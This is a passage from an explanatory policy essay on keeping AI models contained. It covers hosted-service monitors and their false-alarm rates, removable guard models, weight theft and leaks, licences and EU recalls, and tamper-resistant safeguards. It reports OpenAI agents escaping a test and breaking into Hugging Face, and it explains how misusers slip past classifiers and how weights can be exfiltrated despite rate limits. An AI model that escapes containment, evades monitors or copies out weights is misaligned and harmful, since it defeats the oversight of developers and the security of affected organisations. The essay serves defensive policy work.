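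These grades measure what companies publish, so a company with a good private plan could get a low grade. ZURB attributes part of the silence to lawyers' caution about overly specific promises. OpenAI also had the advantage of a recent incident to write about. Still, a general reputation for safety is a poor substitute for a plan. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, but that index covers much more than containment. After July, the most valuable part of any such plan may be an up-to-date list of where the model's copies are.

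### How a monitor works on a hosted service

On a hosted service, every request and answer passes through the provider's servers, which gives a runtime monitor several places to act.

1. When a request arrives, an input classifier gives it a score for how likely it is to seek dangerous help. Above a chosen threshold the service refuses, or hands the request to a weaker model as Anthropic now does with Fable 5.
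2. As the model writes its answer, an output classifier reads the text and can cut it off halfway. This catches cases where an innocent-looking question draws out a dangerous answer.
3. The provider adds up what each account does over days or weeks. One question about growing bacteria is probably homework. Forty questions that follow the order of a laboratory procedure deserve a closer look.
4. If the model is an agent, the provider also logs its actions, such as the commands it runs and the computers it contacts. A monitor can check risky actions before they take effect.

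Developers now rely heavily on the first two steps. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped arguing that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. They began to argue instead that the models were safe because classifiers block harmful answers and security keeps the weights from extremists. A classifier failure therefore matters more than it did when the models lacked those abilities.

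OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a version of the fourth step called auto-review. A second model examines any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on records of the July incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The company also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. The July tests used neither auto-review nor this setup, which changes how the models behave rather than monitoring them.

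After an alarm, the provider can block automatically or ask a person to look. Automatic blocking takes a fraction of a second but often blocks something harmless. A person can read the surrounding conversation and ask a colleague, but this can be slow, as OpenAI's five and a half hours suggest. It seems sensible to block the most dangerous answers automatically and leave decisions such as closing an account to people.

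### False alarms when real cases are rare

Making the monitor more sensitive can cause too many false alarms. Dangerous requests are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless requests means that the monitor wrongly flags a large number of them.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95 and misses 5, but it also flags 9,999 harmless requests. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

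share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that comes to 0.94%, so more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, the day's alarms take 841 hours, which would occupy about 105 people working eight-hour shifts.

The provider can raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. It can also pass every alarm to a slower and better classifier before a person sees it. With made-up but plausible error rates, the three choices compare like this:

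| Monitor | Dangerous requests caught | Missed | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Strict (80% caught, 0.1% false alarms) | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 90 hours |
| Sensitive, then a second check that keeps 90% of real alarms and 2% of false ones | about 86 | about 14 | 200 | 30% | 24 hours |

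The benefit of the second check depends on its rates holding for the hard cases that the first classifier passes to it. If harmless questions about vaccines, for example, confuse both classifiers, the second will clear fewer false alarms than the table shows.

The best row depends on the harm. Missing 20 serious requests for help with a biological weapon would be far worse than missing 20 spam messages. A false alarm also does less harm if the customer merely gets an answer from an older model.

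A person who finds a wording that gets past the strict monitor will use it again, so repeated requests are more likely to all get through than they would be if the monitor caught each one independently. In the independent case, five dangerous requests would all get through with a probability of only 0.2^5, or 0.03%. The account-level records help because a provider that catches one request can go back and read the others.

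Nearly everything in ExploitGym is an attack. OpenAI says that its production classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in the test as unsafe, but a classifier that flags every task can't distinguish a test exercise from a real attack. During such a test, it would be more useful to monitor where the agents' actions go and stop the run as soon as an action reaches a computer outside the test.

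### Guard models, and who can leave them out

OpenAI left its classifiers out of ExploitGym deliberately, and whoever runs an open-weight model has the same choice.

Developers can publish a guard model alongside an open-weight model to do the classifier's job. Meta's Llama Guard, which first appeared in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to check a conversation against a list of forbidden categories. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the category that applies. The guard is a separate file and does not control the main model, so a programmer has to write software that sends the guard each request and each answer and waits for its verdict. A user can remove the guard by deleting that code, or skip it by never downloading it, which is even easier than the two-byte edit to WannaCry.

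Guard models are still useful to honest operators. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model doesn't want it to explain how to launder money. With a free guard model, the bank doesn't have to train its own classifier, and it can adapt the guard's categories to its business. The guard helps protect the bank from misuse by customers, but it can't stop the bank itself from misusing the model, because only safeguards inside the weights come with every download.

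### The companies in between

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. The largest models need several expensive chips, so companies called inference hosts run them on their own servers and sell access by the request. A host sees the text going in and out, just as Anthropic does with Claude, so it can run a guard model, keep records on each account and cut off a customer. Hosts could comply with a law requiring these measures for the requests they process, even though the developer who released the weights has no control over those requests.

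The duty would not fit every kind of hosting. Some customers rent a bare computer from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The company can see how hard the machine is working and how much data it sends, but it would have to search the machine to read the requests. It could usefully check the identity of anyone who rents a lot of chips, but it still would not know what the model is writing.

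Even ordinary hosts would miss some misuse. A careful misuser can spread requests over several hosts so that none of them notices a pattern, or pick a host in a country without the rule. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may insist that the host delete every request immediately. A classifier can still check those requests as they come in, but nobody can review a month of them later.

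There doesn't seem to be a good public figure for how much use a duty on hosts would reach. Hosts can count the requests they serve, and sites such as Hugging Face can count downloads, but one download may serve a whole company for years and another may sit unused on a laptop. People who run models on private computers don't report their use to anyone.

The duty's effect depends on the figure, but also on how many misusers would leave hosts to avoid the monitors. Suppose, as an invented example, that hosts handle 80% of all use of open-weight models and their monitors catch 90% of dangerous requests. If misusers choose hosts as often as everyone else, the duty stops 72% of dangerous requests. If half of the misusers on hosts then move to private machines, it stops only 36%. Some would presumably give up or settle for a smaller model that fits on a home computer, so the duty would still have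 some effect on them. But the most determined misusers, who worry Bengio and colleagues most, are also the most likely to move.

Hugging Face investigated the July breach with GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model released during the Fable 5 ban, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the company ran its own copy, so a duty on inference hosts would not have covered those requests. This was a good use of a model, and a host's monitor might well have interfered with it, because the records of an attack contain the same commands as the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. An attacker can run GLM-5.2 on their own hardware without being admitted to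 any such programme.

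## Keeping weights from being stolen or leaked: LLaMA and after

GLM-5.2 runs on private computers because its developer offered it for download. A hosted model can also end up on private computers if someone steals or leaks its weights, and the developer then cannot shut down those copies or apply filters to them.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta presented LLaMA, a family of four language models. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

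Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and agree to a noncommercial licence. Those it approved downloaded the weights to their own machines, so only their agreement to the licence protected each copy. A week after the release, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 130 GB, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about three hours.

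Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one GitHub repository, llama-dl, which held a script for fetching the weights. Meta also alleged that most of the other users' copies of the repository infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. BitTorrent has no central host that could receive such a notice.

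By then people were already building derivatives. A week before the notice, researchers at Stanford had published Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained to follow instructions for less than $600. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology fine-tuned the same model on Chinese medical knowledge. Vicuna's developers tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the numbers to add to LLaMA's weights, but this did little to restrict access because anyone could get LLaMA from the torrent. Some of these groups presumably had Meta's permission to use LLaMA, so the leak was not responsible for all of this work. Meta released later Llama models for download.

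In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The LLaMA leaker probably also had approved access, in which case neither leak required hacking.

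### What protecting weights involves

Weights are an unusual kind of secret because they are very valuable to a thief but also very large, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. RAND contrasts them with a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

The first measure is therefore to limit who can read the weights. Researchers can test a model by sending it inputs through an interface that doesn't allow copying, and developers can then keep the files on a few guarded systems. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

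A second measure is to limit how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second.

A thief could copy a 500 GB file in less than seven minutes over a line of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 46 days. OpenAI needed nine days in July to discover its agents' break-in. In nine days, a thief on the slower line could copy 97 GB, less than a fifth of the file.

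A line this slow can still be useful, because text is compact. Sending a user 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, takes only 1,600 bits per second, so 1 megabit per second serves about 600 people at once. But a popular service needs many such lines. If a thousand servers each hold a copy and can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can take a different slice from each and have the whole file in 67 minutes. The developer therefore has to monitor the total sent by all the servers as well as the amount sent by each. A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 46 days to under 12, with some loss of quality. Someone could also carry a 500 GB file out of the building on a thumb-sized drive.

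Like the air brake, a cable that physically can't carry more than a megabit per second works when nobody is watching. A limit set in software is weaker because an intruder with administrator rights can raise it. OpenAI's agents obtained such rights over a cluster of research computers in July.

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. To protect the weights in use, confidential computing decrypts them inside protected hardware. A separate server releases the key only after the hardware proves which software it is running. An intruder who copies the contents of memory gets only scrambled data. This is a fail-secure design, because losing the key locks everyone out, including the owner. The owner will therefore want a backup of the key, which could also be stolen. Researchers with physical access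 have also broken the protection on several such chips.

Insider controls cover people with legitimate access. A company can require two people to approve any copying of weights, log each access and vet staff in sensitive jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. A recent case shows why it might want to. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of planting a recording device in a restricted conference room, and that the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Rules about copying weights would not have stopped the recording, which could help a spy learn which employees have access to the weights and whom to approach.

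### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sorts defences by the attackers they should be able to stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct ways to get at weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
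| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. The scores are roughly rounded averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. With so few public thefts to study, this is a reasonable way to start, but it can't give the probability that a company at SL3 will lose its weights in a given year.

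Companies may be unable to reach the top of the scale alone. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of a policy announcement by Anthropic, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. The case for this is good, since the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. But a government that guards the servers would probably also find it easier to switch them off, and the Fable 5 order showed how unsettled the rules for that are.

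### Where the leading developers stand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations include SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Under its older policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, because otherwise it would fall behind. That may be true, but weights could be stolen before other companies adopt the same protections.

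In its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards (quoted in Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic called this security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and added that no leading developer does well enough.

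Faisal also summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The rating fits Anthropic's own account. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, so it probably falls a little short. There is less public evidence for OpenAI's rating, which depends on the newspaper's sources.

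### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents were working within a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find vulnerabilities. They got in through flaws in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. Yildirim reports that they found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat.

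Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including customers' business contacts and some basic account records. It said the researchers had reached no conversations with Claude, source code or weights, and had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company blocked the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security.

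Cathedral presented the intrusion in its draft report as a sign that defences lag far behind new attack methods. It also said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Alex Stamos, who had organised the open letter against the Fable 5 order, read the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem common to most companies, and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

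Both companies had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic sells access to Claude. The separation between the business systems and the weights seems to have held. But if Cathedral deliberately limited what it touched, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that an intruder without such limits would have failed too. A list of salaries and job offers would also help a foreign agency decide which employees to bribe.

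The Slack messages included discussions of advanced models, which securing the weights does not protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of it. A rival with enough know-how and chips can train a similar model without stealing any files, and the original developer's off switch will not work on that model either.

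### The export control that lasted four months

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used. A company would need a licence to send those weights abroad. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

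The rule didn't cover published weights. US export law generally doesn't cover technology that anyone may obtain and pass on, and the department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. A ban on publishing would also have faced a challenge under the First Amendment, since American courts have treated computer code as speech. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints.

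Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. This was sensible, but each new best open-weight model would have freed more closed models from the rule. Oddly, a company that would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

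The rule might have made developers more careful about where they kept their weights, but it would have done little directly against theft, because it relied on licences, which thieves would ignore. The order of June 2026 instead used export law to restrict access to a hosted model, which the government could cut off.

### After one copy has left

A provider can take back access to a model much more easily than a copy of it. In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had not released to the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they got in with the credentials of a contractor's employee and located the model using details from another company's data breach. Anthropic said it had no sign that its own systems were affected. Because the weights stayed on the servers, a provider in that position can revoke the credentials and check the logs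 to see what the group asked.

Once weights are stolen, the developer can't revoke the thief's access or read logs of how the model is used. The developer may not even know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If the thief is a government, it will probably keep quiet about what it has, which at least makes a public leak less likely. A criminal group might sell copies, or post them online as someone did with LLaMA. If the stolen file is still encrypted, though, it is useless without the key.

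Weight security therefore has to succeed at every company that holds a dangerous model, and for as long as the model is dangerous. Suppose that four developers have models with the same dangerous ability and that each has a 5% chance per year of losing its weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out within three years is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

The 5% figure is invented, and the risks are probably not independent, since the same few states would be trying to steal from all four companies. Cutting it to 1% would lower the three-year figure to about 11%, which is a good reason to pay for better security. But RAND also notes that securing particular copies is pointless once a model is public. If another developer releases an equally capable model for download after a year, the four companies' security will have kept that capability from spreading for one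 year, and people will need to have used that year to prepare.

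## Licences and recalls for released files: Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to worry about theft, but it can still attach conditions to the file and try to withdraw it later. Both happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The American company Runway released it for download in October 2022. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child safety nonprofit Thorn, explains that Runway built on earlier work with CompVis, a research group at a university in Munich. Stability AI, a London start-up, provided the computing power.

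### The clause on remote restriction

Runway released the model under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), a licence CompVis had used for an earlier version. The licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model free of charge, except for forbidden purposes such as breaking any law, exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

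Clause 7 goes further by allowing the licensor to block, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence, to update the model electronically, and to change its output through updates. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

On paper this is a kill switch with an update service, but the file has no channel through which either could work. The file is a few gigabytes of numbers. To make a picture, a program on the user's computer loads them, converts the user's description into more numbers, starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of perhaps 25 steps. None of this needs an internet connection. CrowdStrike had its own program on every customer's machine, but people run Stable Diffusion with software that others wrote, and they can choose software that doesn't connect to any server.

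Runway could have tried to make one version of the file check with a server when opened, because its format can hold program instructions as well as numbers. But a careful user would treat such hidden instructions as a virus, and anyone can copy the numbers into a format that holds only numbers.

The clause makes more sense for a hosted model, which the licence also covers, because a licensor that runs the model on its own servers can cut users off. For a sister licence, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* cites the same clause as one way to enforce the terms, depending on how the licensor has made the model available. A successor licence for later versions of Stable Diffusion, dated November 2022, keeps the right to restrict use remotely but drops the right to update the model and the duty to use the latest version (ScanCode LicenseDB, *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*).

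The duty to use the latest version probably never obliged anyone to move from version 1.5 to version 2, because the licence defines "the Model" as the files that come with it. Such a duty might have been useful, since later versions made it much harder to create harmful images. The licensor also can't easily cancel the permission, because the copyright licence is "irrevocable" and no clause ends it for misuse. A lawyer could still argue that the permission was always subject to the conditions, so someone who misused the model never had it.

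### What Stanford found in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. The nonprofit LAION had compiled the list automatically. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet.

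American law bars most researchers from looking at such images, so Thiel's team had to find them without viewing them:

1. They took the links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with databases of known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the material, checked the matches.
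3. The team then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, because pictures of the same victims tended to cluster together.

They found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). That is about one suspected image for every 1.8 million links. Thiel called the 3,226 figure a significant undercount, partly because many images had gone offline and the databases of known images are incomplete.

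It is unclear how much these images changed the model, because a generator trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Thiel thought the abuse images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies of an image could reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

LAION took the dataset offline at once. It later published a new version with thousands of links removed, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports. But anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one to see which links were removed, a risk 404 Media had pointed out in 2023. The new version also doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

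Many people had the model on their own machines, so Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said of it, "We can't take that back". *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) also reports Thiel's more modest proposal that legitimate platforms should stop offering the model for download.

### The main page comes down

Eight months later, the model's main page was still on Hugging Face. Two AI safety experts writing an article for IEEE Spectrum asked the company why, and it replied that it did not tolerate abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version. Shortly before the article came out, at the end of August 2024, the experts found that the page was gone. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not answer (IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making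 Child Porn?* (2024)). Runway's reasons are therefore unknown, though the experts thought their questions had prompted the removal.

People had downloaded the model from that page more than 6 million times in the previous month, which made it the most popular image generator on the site. For a while after the page was removed, programs that fetched the model from the old address got an error. In September a user proposed a two-line correction to the sample code for Hyper-SD, a derivative by the Chinese company ByteDance, because the old address no longer worked (CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*).

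By 7 September a community account had put a copy on Hugging Face itself. When someone asked on the company's forum why the original page returned an error, another user pointed to this copy "with the same content" (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads of the copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Each figure covers roughly the past month, so the copy was getting less than two thirds of the original's traffic in April and less than 40% in November. It's hard to say how much of the fall was due to the removal, because much better image generators had come out by then. The figures also include automatic downloads by software, so they don't show how many people downloaded the copy.

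Other copies remained available. Civitai, a site popular with makers of AI pornography, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told the IEEE Spectrum writers that it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse. In September 2025 the hosting company DeepInfra was still charging per request for access to the model.

Thorn reported in a November 2024 case study that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the most popular means of making abuse images in the dark web communities it studied. Their makers had trained them further on adult pornography. Some offenders then fine-tune them again on images of a specific child. Photorealistic AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the abuse files in those communities, a share that had stayed fairly stable since June 2023. But 82.8% of the AI-generated images Thorn sampled looked photorealistic, up from 66%.

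A platform could do more than Hugging Face did. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested in 2023 that platforms could fingerprint misused models as they already fingerprint abuse images. An exact fingerprint would have caught an identical copy uploaded a week later. It would miss a file with a single number changed, so catching derivatives would require looser matching. Still, blocking identical copies takes little effort, and many people who download a model wouldn't look further.

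### Whom a licence can reach

A licence mainly gives the licensor grounds to sue, but it isn't clear who the licensor of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is. The licence text lists two researchers "and contributors", while Runway published the model and Stability AI paid for much of the work. When Hugging Face received an earlier request to take the model's page down, it flagged the rights as possibly disputed between the two companies and waited for a formal legal request (Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)*), and the page stayed up.

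*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a close reading of the licence, points out a similar gap further down the chain. Anyone who passes on the model has to make the restrictions enforceable but has no duty to enforce them, and the licence doesn't make clear who could. The paper also questions how far the drafters wanted to act against misuse and how far they wanted to signal ethical concern. Copyright may not cover weights at all, because a training program sets them rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licensor has to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms.

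Licence terms matter little to people who make abuse images. They are usually anonymous, and a claim for breach of licence adds very little to the prison sentence they already risk. In one American case that Thorn cites, a psychiatrist who had sexually exploited a minor and used AI to make abuse images received a 40-year sentence.

Licences work better on companies, which are identifiable and have assets and lawyers. The South Korean operator SK Telecom, for instance, has published a guide to complying with this licence (*CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*). A licence or a copyright claim can also make a platform act, as Meta's notice to GitHub about LLaMA did. BigScience's licence drafters say that the restrictions deter people even when nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible. They concede that this deterrent may not be enough once a model is openly available.

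Meta's later experience with Llama is a harder test, because the company knew who was breaking its terms, which forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had published a paper on ChatBIT, a military tool they made by fine-tuning an early Llama model. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Its standard Llama licence lets it end a user's permission and demand deletion, which the Stable Diffusion licence does not. But a Chinese court would be very unlikely to order a military academy to delete a file at an American company's request, and Meta would have no way to check that the academy had deleted it.

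A few days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. They presumably wanted permission because they would otherwise have had to follow the ban, so in practice the ban had restricted the American military more than the Chinese one. There seems to have been no prominent lawsuit against these researchers or anyone else over the use restrictions of an open-weight licence in 2025 or 2026.

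### Withdrawal and recall in European law

A government can order measures that a licensor can only request. The European Union's AI Act defines two of them, withdrawal and recall, in *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. Both terms come from product safety law. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If a toaster is faulty, for example, a withdrawal removes it from shops, while a recall covers the toasters people already have at home.

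Both definitions require only that a measure *aim* at a result, so they are easier to satisfy than they sound. A developer that asks every known user to delete a file has taken such a measure, even if most ignore the request. The definition of recall also leaves out many home users, because it covers only systems made available to deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation using a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist running Stable Diffusion on a laptop is not one.

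*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and turn any commitments the provider offers into binding ones. It can fine a provider that refuses a request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI *systems*, not *models*. The Commission would probably apply the same definitions to models, but a provider could contest this.

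These powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it was weighing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins at other organisations, but it told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies keep their leading models on servers, so a recall would look much like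 the Fable 5 shutdown.

The Commission probably couldn't use Article 93 against Stable Diffusion 1.5 today. If a model was on the market before August 2025, the Act gives its provider until August 2027 to comply. The model may also be too small to count as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 arithmetic operations in training as a rough threshold, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably took about half that.

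### What an order could do to a downloaded file

Suppose that the Commission ordered the recall of a newer open-weight model that clearly fell under the Act. The result would depend on where each copy was:

| Where the copy is | What the order could achieve | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own download page | The developer deletes it | Nothing on that page |
| Hugging Face, Civitai and similar sites | The developer asks them to delist the model | Copies under other names, and sites that refuse |
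| Companies that sell access by the request | They stop serving customers in the EU | Service elsewhere |
| A European company that runs its own copy | It stops using the model, if the notice reaches it | The file and its backups |
| A private person's computer | A public warning | The working model |
| Derivatives by other developers | Little without separate action against each of them | Most of them |

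The order could therefore achieve delisting and notice. The definition of recall mentions "return to the provider", but this makes no sense for a file, because anyone who sends back a copy still has the original.

Delisting and notice still have some value. A bank that learns of a serious flaw will want to stop using the model, and its lawyers will insist on it if a recall is in force. Most businesses would probably comply, but a few holders who don't can undo much of the delisting. The Commission could find that the developer had done everything the law required while the people the Commission was most worried about kept using the model.

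For this reason *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the web software project Drupal, places duties on whoever controls each step. Developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments could block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The essay reserves "catastrophic" for mass casualties and comparable disasters, so its test would have allowed the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5. That seems too lenient, since the release was just as irreversible as a more dangerous model's would be. In this case, though, a much less burdensome step than a ban was available. Thiel said LAION could have checked its links with a method like his before publishing them.

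Google checked the training data for its Imagen image generator before deciding whether to release the model. It had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset from the same nonprofit. In 2022 an audit of that dataset found pornography and racist slurs, and Google decided not to release the model, so there were no distributed copies to recall.

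## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to build a fail-safe into the model, training it so that anyone who tries to remove its safeguards is left with a model that is either still safe or useless. Unlike a filter on a server, this fail-safe would be part of every copy. Two of the best-known attempts are Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2024, and SEAM, a "self-destructive" design from 2025. Both did well when their creators tested them, but much worse when other people did.

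### Why ordinary refusals come off so easily

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals, or by rewarding answers that people judge to be safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this mainly changes the first few words of an answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when they made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". That model had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions.

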